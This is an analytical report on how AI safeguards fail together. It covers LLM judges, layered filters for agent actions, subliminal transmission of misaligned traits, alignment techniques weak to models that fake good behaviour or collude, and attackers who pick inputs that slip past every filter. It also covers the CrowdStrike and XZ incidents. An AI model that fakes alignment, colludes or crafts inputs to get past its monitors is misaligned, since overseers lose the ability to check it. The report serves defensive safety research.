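The number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however many judges with this correlation a company adds. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single judge was right on 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Kohli puts human annotators at 5.8 effective votes on the same measure, though the comparison favours them somewhat because human opinion also defined the correct answer.

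### The choice of baseline

A high correlation can also come from the way a researcher defines an error. In May 2026, Spiro published *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a study of forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were all old models by then. Spiro asked each model for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 for the three pairs, and Spiro concluded that the models work as a single oracle with some noise. Because some outcomes may have leaked into the training data, Spiro also excluded the 27% of questions on which all three models were right and extremely confident. The average correlation on the remaining questions was 0.78.

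Leaked answers are a smaller problem than the way Spiro defines an error, which is the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome scored as 1 or 0. Both models' errors contain the same outcome, so they are highly correlated even if the forecasts are random. Two forecasters who answer 50% to everything would have errors with a correlation of 1. If half the questions resolve as "yes", the outcome has a variance of 0.25. If two forecasters then pick unrelated random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86, which is higher than any that Spiro measured. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

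Benchmark studies face a similar problem. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, February 2026) re-analysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) Monoculture here means that many organisations rely on the same component, or on components that behave alike. The earlier baselines accounted for each model's accuracy but not for each question's difficulty. When Jo and colleagues added difficulty, estimated from the models' answers, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

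Suppose two models from developer A answer 100 questions. Each model has a 90% chance of being right on 50 of them and a 50% chance on the rest, and one model's result on a question does not affect the other's. Both models are therefore 70% accurate overall, and an analyst who considers only accuracy expects them to be both right or both wrong on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of questions. On average, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of the first 50 and 50% of the rest, or 66 questions in total. The analyst could mistake the extra eight for evidence of a link between the models, when they result from some questions being harder than others.

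An analyst who estimates difficulty from these two models alone would call the second 50 questions hard, expect 66 agreements and find no excess. If the analyst adds many models from other developers, and these are right 90% of the time on all 100 questions, the second 50 no longer look hard in general. The analyst would then find excess agreement between the original two models and attribute it to a weakness specific to developer A.

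| Baseline | Expected agreements | Observed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 58 | 66 | 8 |
| Accuracy and difficulty, estimated from A's models | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| Accuracy and difficulty, estimated mainly from other developers' models | about 58 | 66 | about 8 |

Whichever baseline is used, A's two models are both wrong on the same 13 questions, compared with nine if their errors were independent. A deployer that used one model to check the other would miss these errors. The baseline matters when choosing a remedy. If the questions are hard for every model, changing supplier would not help. If they are hard only for A's models, a checker from another developer that errs on 10% of questions would miss about three errors instead of 13.

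Jo and colleagues saw the same reversal in real data. OpenAI's models did not appear correlated when analysed alone, but a correlation emerged as other companies' models were added. An analysis limited to very similar models can therefore miss how similar they are. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of shared errors. On Hugging Face, models clustered by contributor and family rather than by the kind of question they were good at, which the researchers take as a sign of some monoculture. They could not tell whether there was monoculture among the models on HELM.

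Later results are just as sensitive to these choices. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, August 2026) reported a median CAPA of 0.498 over 27,842 questions, but the correlation remaining after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018. Kohli had found almost the opposite, with difficulty explaining only about 7% of the judges' shortfall from independent voting, or 14% on a finer scale. Zinner inferred difficulty from the models' answers, while Kohli inferred it from how much the human annotators disagreed. A sentence that every model gets wrong but hardly any people do therefore counts as a hard question in Zinner's analysis and as a shared error in Kohli's. Kohli's definition is more useful to a company that replaces human reviewers with models.

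A single model can also shape the result. Ali (2026) studied 24 models in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* and found that the largest shared pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a smaller excess remained without that model. A preference for an answer letter such as C would be irrelevant to a filter that reads free text.

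Averages over ordinary questions may also understate the risk from an attacker, who chooses the inputs. In one of Zinner's tests, severely conflicting instructions made joint failures 4.3 times as common.

### Whether another developer's model is a better checker

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with downloadable weights from five families. They counted how often two models accepted the same false claim, which is the error that matters when one checks the other. For most of the comparison, they read each model's verdict with a probe, a simple classifier of the model's internal activity rather than its text. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share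 that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The effect is small because correlated errors accounted for only about half of the cases in these tests where two models accepted the same false claim. The other half arose because both models often err. A modest fall in correlation therefore lowers the joint failure rate by about one percentage point, and a less accurate second model can cancel that gain. Joint failure rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would learn much more by measuring a few candidate pairs on its own cases than by simply buying from a second supplier.

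Measuring shared mistakes usually requires an answer key, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of them without one. They gave the models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that accept both share an error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their text answers were false, and this check could prove 2% to 11% false without an answer key. It can't detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

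Other studies also find that whether two models share a developer is a poor guide to how often they make the same mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 small models that estimated unfamiliar quantities. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, and errors were not distinguishably more alike within a model family than between families. At that correlation, estimates from 30 models carry about as much information as 1.65 independent estimates. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on a mixed set of questions, and of 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set.

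Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would count against every model at once. Still, correlations between pairs do not determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose harmful requests come in four equally common types, and three filters each miss half of all requests. Each pair misses a quarter of requests together, as independence predicts, so the correlation between any two filters is zero. If all three filters miss the first type and a different single filter misses each of the others, a quarter of requests pass all three. If no filter misses the first type and a different pair misses each of the others, no requests pass all three.

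There may be better ways to choose a partner model than by its developer. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), Tieman and Markou collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much better two models' answers compress together than apart, which indicates how much structure the answers share. After adjusting for length and the mix of characters, they found that pairs with less shared structure gave fewer identical wrong answers on all ten groups of benchmarks, though the relationship was modest (average correlation −0.22). Groups of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. That is a useful gain for a method that needs no answer key, but it leaves most shared errors in place. Nearly all of this evidence comes from quiz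 questions, whereas *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) deals with safeguards in combination.

### Sources of the overlap

Developers train their models on large parts of the same public internet, so separately trained models can all learn a misconception that is common there. Spiro suggests that models also share mistakes because human raters reward similar kinds of answer at different companies, and because nearly all models use the same basic design, the transformer. Goel and colleagues offer some support for the role of training methods, since errors converged more strongly among models that developers had trained to follow instructions. They also found that using a different design, Mamba, may not be enough to make errors diverge. Nobody has properly separated these causes, which would take equally capable models that differ in only one of them.

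Models can also pick up mistakes from each other through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". Developers try to prevent this by filtering the outputs first, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that filtering can fail. In one experiment, a teacher model that favoured owls generated data consisting only of number sequences, and a student trained on that data came to favour owls too. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that broadly misaligned behaviour can spread in the same way.

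*Subliminal Learning* reports that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model, the model both started from before further training. This would limit the effect's spread between developers that train their models from scratch. It does not protect a deployer that builds its filter from the same open model it wants to check and then trains the filter on that model's outputs.

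Research in 2026 has made the condition less certain. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a shared origin as the setting in which the effect appears most consistently. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites an experiment in which ordinary language, unlike numbers, carried a trait between models with different architectures. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of training that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. If that is right, developers could avoid the problem by training the whole model. This explanation is hard to check for OpenAI's models, in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably, because OpenAI does not publish how its customer training service works.

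### Shared algorithms and shared data

Companies may have good reasons to choose the same model even if the result is worse for all of them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analysed two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself or buy a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every customer. If both buy it, the firm that chooses second gets the vendor's second choice. With its own ranking, that firm would often get its own first choice, which is better on average under the paper's conditions. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that buying the vendor's ranking can be each firm's best choice whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people if neither bought it.

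Safeguards do not compete for candidates, so the theorem does not apply directly, but a deployer can face a similar choice. Suppose the developer's classifier misses 5% of harmful requests. The deployer can add a filter that misses the same 5%, or a less accurate one that misses 10% independently of the classifier. The first filter would still let 5% of harmful requests through and the second only 0.5%, so a deployer who compared only the filters' test scores would choose the less useful one.

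Critics dispute how serious monoculture is in hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in one kind of hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) notes that a vendor can combine several independent algorithms into one product, which can work as well as or better than each firm using its own algorithm. A vendor of AI filters could do the same. Its customers would benefit from varied judgements, but an outage at the vendor would still affect all of them.

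*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, November 2026) examines whether several models trained on the same dataset can fail separately. If an error comes from random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples, training again with new choices may avoid it. Under certain conditions, the chance that every model errs on a given case then shrinks exponentially with the number of models. Retraining does not help when the error comes from a gap in the data.

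Suppose one kind of attack makes up one in 1,000 harmful requests. A random sample of 1,000 requests has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 37% chance of containing no example of it, and every filter trained on such a sample may miss the attack. With 5,000 requests, the chance falls to 0.7%. The chance is the same if five companies each collect their own random sample of 1,000 and none of the samples contains an example, but it stays at 37% if all five train on one public sample of 1,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for gaps of this kind, there is in general no substitute for more independent data. Their proof covers simple yes-or-no classifiers, which include many safety filters.

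## Several safeguards tested on the same cases

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (October 2026), by Chenglin Yang of the University of Lancashire, measures how often safeguards for AI agents let the same harmful actions through. Quiz questions show how often language models share mistakes, but they don't measure this. Agents are models that can operate tools such as a command line. One command from an agent can delete a company's database, so deployers often check each proposed action before it runs, using fixed rules, another language model, or both.

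### Rules and model judges

Yang compared a set of rules from AgentTrust, a safety program Yang developed, with four language models acting as judges. The rules are 174 text patterns that signal a risky action. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each safeguard could answer allow, warn, block or review, where "review" passes the decision to a person.

The test contained 1,119 actions, including 560 that a safeguard should block. Of these dangerous actions, 129 came from the collection that Yang had used to tune the rules, and 344 from a later collection by the same project. The other 87 involved cloud accounts, databases and software supply chains, which the rules were not designed to cover.

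If a request for review counts as a catch, the rules missed 75 of the 560 dangerous actions (13.4%). Haiku and Opus missed 59 each (10.5%), Sonnet missed 95 (17.0%), and GPT-5.5 missed 8 (1.4%).

In the test, adding the rules to Opus would catch more dangerous actions than adding Haiku, even though Haiku misses fewer on its own (10.5%, against 13.4% for the rules). Of the 59 dangerous actions that Opus missed, the rules caught 52 and Haiku caught 30. If Haiku and Opus failed independently, both would miss 10.5% × 10.5% = 1.1% of dangerous actions, or about 6, but both missed 29. If the rules and Opus failed independently, both would miss 13.4% × 10.5% = 1.4%, or about 8, and both missed 7. The correlation between misses is 0.43 for Haiku and Opus, and −0.02 for the rules and Opus.

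Yang also converts each result into a number of independent layers:

n = ln P(both miss) / ln √(p1·p2)

Here p1 and p2 are the two miss rates. Two safeguards that fail independently score 2. The rules and Opus score 2.06, while Haiku and Opus score 1.32, so Haiku adds about a third of an independent layer. The score can be misleading when one safeguard is much weaker than the other, because it exceeds 1 even if the weaker one catches nothing the stronger one misses. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible score next to each result.

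GPT-5.5's low miss rate depends on people. It asked for a review of 47 dangerous actions, and if nobody is there to stop them, its misses rise from 8 to 55 (9.8%). The other safeguards asked for review less often. On this stricter count, the rules missed 78 actions, Haiku 76, Opus 61 and Sonnet 107, and the pairs compare as follows:

| Pair | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|
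| Rules and Opus | 8.5 | 7 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 7.7 | 10 |
| Rules and Haiku | 10.6 | 14 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 14.9 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6.0 | 27 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 7.5 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 10.5 | 32 |
| Haiku and Opus | 8.3 | 35 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 14.5 | 52 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 11.7 | 53 |

Pairs of judges failed together three to four and a half times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Over the whole test, adding rules to a model therefore helped more than adding a second model, and the rules also helped more than a fourth model did. Of the 32 actions that all three Claude judges missed, GPT-5.5 stopped 13 and the rules stopped 28.

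A safeguard's own miss rate poorly predicted how many dangerous actions it would catch that other safeguards missed. Yang's extra rules for cloud services cut the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions, yet it caught two or three that each group of three judges had missed.

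### How far the advantage of rules extends

The rules did much worse on unfamiliar actions, missing 46 (53%) of the 87 in the collection they were not designed for. Yang made 12 comparisons, each between a pair that included the rules and a pair of judges. The pairs with rules did better in all 12 on the 344 actions from the project's later collection, but in only one on the 87 unfamiliar actions. A safeguard that fails independently but misses half of all cases still lets through about half of what its partner misses.

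The developers had also repaired the rules whenever an action in the later collection exposed a gap, which could have inflated the results for that collection. The repairs probably made little difference, because using the unrepaired rules changed the result for only one dangerous action. The rules and a judge never both missed any of the 129 actions used for tuning, but this is less informative because those actions had shaped the rules.

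Yang then tried 558 risky pieces of code from another team's test. Every safeguard missed most of them. Pairs that included rules scored only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, but still did better than pairs of judges.

Yang does not claim to have established independence, even in the main test. Before calculating the result, Yang set a standard based on the odds ratio, which is the odds that one safeguard misses an action when the other has missed it, divided by the odds when the other has caught it. The ratio is 1 if the two safeguards fail independently, and Yang required strong evidence that it lay between 0.5 and 2. No pair that included the rules met this standard. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the plausible range was wide, from 0.31 to 10, because GPT-5.5 missed so few actions.

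### Difficulty and shared weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee showed that separately built programs can fail together just because some cases are harder than others. To estimate how much this contributes to joint misses, Yang took each pair of safeguards and scored each action's difficulty as the share of the other safeguards that missed it. Yang then compared the pair's joint misses among actions of similar difficulty.

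The share of the judges' excess joint misses explained by difficulty depended on which safeguards Yang used to measure difficulty. When a request for review counted as a catch, the share was 54% using only the other two judges and 32% with the rules included. When a request for review did not count as a catch, the figures were 62% and 48%. Haiku and Opus jointly missed about 23 more actions than independence predicts, so the first two percentages would attribute about 12 or 7 of these to difficulty. The rules' misses are weak evidence of which actions are hard for a language model, so including them makes the score a less precise measure of difficulty. As with Zinner's quiz questions, a score based on other models' mistakes cannot show whether people would find an action hard.

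Yang concludes that the data are not enough to determine how much of the overlap comes from difficulty, and that the unexplained remainder is not evidence of a shared flaw. Disguised commands, such as encoded ones, were one possible shared weakness. Pairs of judges both missed these less often than other actions, but each pair had at most three joint misses, so the test could detect only a strong effect.

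### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

Filters and rules act on a model after its developer has trained it. If the training fails to make the model safe, every deployer that uses the model inherits the problem. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider whether different training and design techniques would fail under the same conditions. They argued for each conclusion without running experiments.

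Learning from human feedback, the first of the seven techniques, rewards a model for answers people prefer. Learning from AI feedback uses another model's preferences instead. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two models argue opposing sides and a person picks the winner. In iterated amplification, a person breaks hard tasks into parts for weaker models, which are then trained on the combined work. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals.

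| Condition for failure | Vulnerable techniques | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | None |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| The model learns early to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
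| Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Developers will not accept the cost or loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |

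The three cheapest techniques have nearly the same weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation get identical verdicts, and human feedback differs from them only on collusion. A developer that used all three would be relying on techniques exposed to the same five conditions.

Scientist AI differs most from these three. Every firm verdict Dung and Mai give on it is the opposite of their verdict on learning from AI feedback. Scientist AI would therefore add the most variety, but its main weakness is cost, so companies under competitive pressure are least likely to adopt it. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue it. They also recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, which share only one weakness in the table, the failure of good behaviour to carry over to new situations.

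Some of the verdicts are doubtful because the table and the text disagree. The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both. The text treats very capable AI as a condition for Scientist AI's failure, while the table marks this as unclear.

The table also can't show how strongly the techniques' failures are correlated. It counts a technique as vulnerable to deception if the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing when deception occurs, whether that chance is 2% or 90%. It also doesn't show how likely each condition is. Six techniques share the weakness in carrying good behaviour over to new situations, but they could still fail in different situations. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is most useful for suggesting which combinations to test.

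### An attacker who chooses the cases

A measured correlation holds only for the mix of cases in the test. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies Littlewood and Miller's formula for joint failure to systems that detect intruders on computer networks. The formula averages over all cases, weighted by how often each occurs. The environment determines those frequencies in ordinary engineering, but in security attackers determine them and can therefore change the correlation without altering either safeguard.

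Suppose two filters each miss 10% of typical harmful requests, and their failures are independent, so 1% of requests pass both. An attacker searches until they find requests in that 1%, then uses them for half of all attempts and typical requests for the rest. Each filter now misses 55% of the attempts, and 50.5% pass both, compared with the 30% expected if the failures were still independent. The correlation between the filters' failures has risen from 0 to 0.82. If the attacker used only the requests known to pass both filters, every attempt would succeed.

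Safeguards are more likely to fail together on inputs chosen to pass every layer than on typical inputs. An attacker who focuses on one filter is less dangerous, because the other may flag a request that gets past the first.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that attacks got past six safeguards working together 57% of the time, although separate tests had suggested 47%. They advise treating any estimate of diversity made with a weaker attacker as an upper bound. This advice applies to Yang's estimate, because the test included no attacker who adapted to the safeguards. Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and that a score near 2 offers no assurance against such a person.

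To limit the attacker's advantage, Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring each safeguard separately for each type of attack. Suppose two filters together miss 0.4% of a common type and 12% of a rare type that makes up 5% of the test. The average is just under 1%, but an attacker who uses only the rare type succeeds 12% of the time. With separate figures, the deployer would see this weakness and know to look for a safeguard that is strong against the rare type.

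### Safeguards that belong to different organisations

Yang's broad finding probably carries over to safeguards with different owners, but the exact rates do not. Yang later tested a fifth judge, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, on 431 of the dangerous actions. On the stricter count, its misses had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.50 with those of the other four judges, all from other companies, but only 0.06 with those of the rules. Whether two safeguards missed the same actions therefore depended more on their type than on who built them.

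Individual miss rates were much less stable. When Yang repeated the test with earlier Claude models, Sonnet missed 21 dangerous actions instead of 95, but it raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless ones instead of 4. Yang had also delivered the cases differently, so the model version may not explain the whole change. The pairs with rules still failed almost independently, while the pairs of judges again did not.

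A deployer that rents a safeguard may not know which version is running. Yang requested Opus 5 throughout the main test, but the older Opus 4.8 answered in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, only the model name recorded with each reply showed the switch. The older version handled 79% of the unfamiliar dangerous actions and 32% of those from the tuning collection, so the switch was most common where the rules were weakest. Yang draws no conclusion about the cause.

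A correlation measured in one research team's test could also be too low or too high for safeguards in use. In Yang's test, every safeguard judged the same proposed action and none went offline. Real safeguards can fail together in an outage, so the measured correlation could be too low. They can also catch different cases because they see different information, so it could be too high.

Separately owned antivirus products offer a closer comparison. Pairs of them caught much more than single products did, but less than they would have if their failures were independent. Researchers have also begun to test commercial AI filters on shared sets of cases. *RealHarm* (2025) tests ten moderation systems on conversations in which real AI products had failed, and *Lost in Moderation* (2025) compares five services from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anyone with each service's verdict on each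 case could calculate joint miss rates as Yang did.

Such a test would still cover only the filters that companies sell. A research team can record every safeguard's verdict on every case, but in practice each company keeps its own records, so a developer cannot check whether AWS's monitoring caught what the developer's own classifiers missed.

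## CrowdStrike and XZ Utils in 2024: a shared security product and a shared library

Companies rarely publish enough to show whether their safeguards failed together, but two software incidents in 2024 left detailed records. Neither began with an AI model. In July, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security product crashed millions of computers in organisations that had little else in common. In March, an engineer discovered that XZ Utils, a small program shared by many versions of Linux, contained a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers.

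### A security update that crashed the computers

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors a company's computers for signs of attack and blocks malicious activity. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told a U.S. House hearing in September 2024 that this lets Falcon monitor everything that happens on the machine and detect an intruder's attempts to disable it. But an error in the kernel crashes the whole computer instead of one program.

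Falcon receives two kinds of update. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions of the program go first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, though customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other kind, Rapid Response Content, is data that specifies which suspicious behaviour the installed program should look for. CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 of these updates a day and sent each one to all customers at once, including those who had chosen to stay on an older version of the program.

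The fault dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike introduced a new type of detection pattern. The definition of this type listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how several checks missed the mismatch. All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard, which matches any value, for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. The first patterns that CrowdStrike sent to customers, in March and April, also used a wildcard there. A validator checked every update before release, but it was based on the 21 inputs in the definition rather than the 20 that the program supplied. Microsoft's certification tested the program with the data files that existed at the time, so it could not have covered patterns written later.

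At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which required a specific value for the 21st input. Computers crashed when they tried to read that input, which did not exist. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but many of the crashed computers needed manual repair.

Several of these checks shared the assumption that the definition was correct. They also weakened each other, because each apparent success made another test seem less necessary. CrowdStrike says it released the July patterns because of the March tests, its trust in the validator, and the success of the earlier patterns.

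### Separate security teams, the same 78 minutes

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update crashed 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was disproportionate because Falcon's customers run many critical services. They included 298 of the 500 largest US companies and 43 of the 50 states. Geller, a reporter for Cybersecurity Dive, puts the losses of the 500 largest companies alone at more than $5 billion.

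Hospitals provide the best measurements. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned the internet-facing systems of 2,232 US hospitals and found disruptions at 759 of them (34%) immediately after the update. Some hospitals would have had technical trouble that day anyway, but failed connections for exchanging health records rose to 128, from an average of six a day in the preceding two weeks, so the update probably caused most of them. Most services recovered within six hours, while about 8% of the outages lasted more than 48 hours.

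These organisations had their own security staff and policies, but they had all left the timing of data updates to CrowdStrike. A computer was at risk if it ran Windows and a Falcon version from February 2024 or later, and was online during the 78 minutes. Macs and Linux machines running Falcon were unaffected, as were Windows machines that were switched off. A backup server with the same software would have crashed along with the main one. For these machines, β, the common-cause share of failures in the beta-factor model, was close to 1.

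In the CrowdStrike outage, the common cause of failure was itself a safeguard, the Falcon security software. A firm that had installed Falcon on every Windows computer could lose them all, but computers without it kept running. Falcon's failure also stopped its customers' services, whereas an outage of Microsoft's Azure content filter removes the protection but leaves the service running. In 2026 attackers exploited similar trust in security tools by compromising a security scanner.

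At the House hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell recalled that another security company, Symantec, had crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec then began releasing updates in stages, added an automatic way to undo them, and moved code out of the kernel. In 2024, CrowdStrike released its program updates in stages but not its data updates, although both could crash a computer.

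### How an attacker became the maintainer of XZ Utils

Linux distributions such as Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora assemble an operating system from thousands of separately written programs. One of these programs is XZ Utils, which compresses files. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby.

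The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how someone using the name Jia Tan took over much of Collin's role. Jia Tan sent a harmless contribution in October 2021 and more useful ones over the following months. From April 2022, accounts named Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over control. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. The complainants' email addresses seem to have appeared nowhere else online, even in leaked data, so the attacker probably invented both complainants to put pressure on Collin.

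By the end of 2022, the attacker, Jia Tan, could change the code directly. As a co-maintainer, Jia Tan did not need anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). In March 2023, Jia Tan published a first release and arranged to receive the bug reports from Google's automated testing service, one of the project's outside safeguards.

The backdoor followed in February 2024. It would have let the attacker run commands on a server without logging in, through OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely. OpenSSH does not itself use XZ, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified it to work with another component that did. Arch, Gentoo and NixOS had not made that change, so the backdoor could not reach OpenSSH on those systems.

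### Why the distributions' reviews missed the backdoor

Each distribution has its own maintainers, who could in principle have inspected the new version separately, but they all depended on what the XZ project gave them. Most of the backdoor was inside test files of compressed data, which are normally common in a compression program and which a reviewer can't read like ordinary code. The instructions that activated the backdoor were only in the release archive that distributions download, not in the public repository where developers examine changes. This difference also looked normal, because release archives usually contain some extra files.

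Automated tools did raise alarms. Gentoo's users saw crashes on the day of the release, apparently because of a genuine bug in a related feature. From 4 March, a memory-checking tool on Red Hat's distributions reported errors at the entry point of the backdoor itself. Jia Tan published a supposed fix on 8 March and the next day replaced the files containing the backdoor to stop the errors, saying that the new files would be easier to reproduce. The distributions' engineers had naturally asked Jia Tan to explain the warning, and Jia Tan used it to improve the attack. This was a cascade, because once the attacker controlled the project, reports sent to its maintainers no longer protected anyone.

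Andres Freund, a software engineer with no role in XZ, found the backdoor while investigating slow logins on test versions of Debian. Freund reports in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that a failed login took 0.807 seconds with the backdoored library and 0.299 seconds without it. He had also noticed errors from a memory-checking tool. He first suspected someone had tampered with Debian's package, then traced the problem to XZ's own releases. He warned the distributions on 28 March, 33 days after the first backdoored release, and they began withdrawing it the same day.

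Freund says he is not a security researcher. He had an advantage because he measured how long the program took to run, while reviewers had looked at what its files appeared to contain. The attacker had worked hard to mislead anyone reading the code but had not hidden the extra half-second. Littlewood and Miller's theory predicts this benefit from using a method with different weaknesses.

The discovery also depended on luck, since Freund might not have noticed a faster backdoor. One discovery also can't show how many other backdoors remain hidden. Separately, on 5 March, developers of the component that connected OpenSSH to XZ accepted a change that removed the connection. Their aim was to reduce unnecessary dependencies, but according to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, the change would apparently have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it.

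### Different kinds of sharing

Falcon's customers ran the same code and received the same update within the same 78 minutes. More security staff at a hospital would not have helped, because CrowdStrike gave customers no chance to test the data first. Linux distributions could test new versions of XZ Utils before adopting them, and they adopted them at different times. They had also made different choices about OpenSSH, which protected some of them. But they all got the code, and the explanations of its odd behaviour, from the same source, so adding more reviewers who read the same repository would have helped little.

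Participants at a meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) said that customers of proprietary software have to trust the vendor, while users of open-source software trust the source code and the process that delivers it. Anyone could read XZ's source code, but the attacker controlled the process that turned it into a release.

The faults also differed in how easy they were to notice. The Falcon fault was obvious as soon as computers crashed, so the main problem was how many machines it reached before CrowdStrike could react. The XZ backdoor caused few symptoms, and an attacker was explaining those away. A measure that would have prevented most of the CrowdStrike outage may do nothing against a backdoor. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) matches possible countermeasures to particular stages of the XZ attack.

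### Staged updates

CrowdStrike now releases its detection data in stages, first to its own systems, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers can also choose to wait longer. If the July update had gone to 1% of the affected machines first, and CrowdStrike had stopped the rollout when they crashed, about 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) also requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually.

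Waiting leaves computers without the latest information about attacks, as Meyers acknowledged at the House hearing, and CrowdStrike cannot override a customer's decision to wait, even in an emergency. The company sends out 10 to 12 updates a day, or about 4,000 a year. If one update every ten years would cause an outage like that of July 2024, staging would delay about 40,000 updates to prevent one outage. A loss of $5 billion spread over those updates is $125,000 each, so staging would be worthwhile if the average delay cost all customers together less than that. The true threshold is probably higher, since the $5 billion leaves out hospitals, governments and smaller firms. But even an hour's delay to an urgent update against an attack already under way could cost much more than the average.

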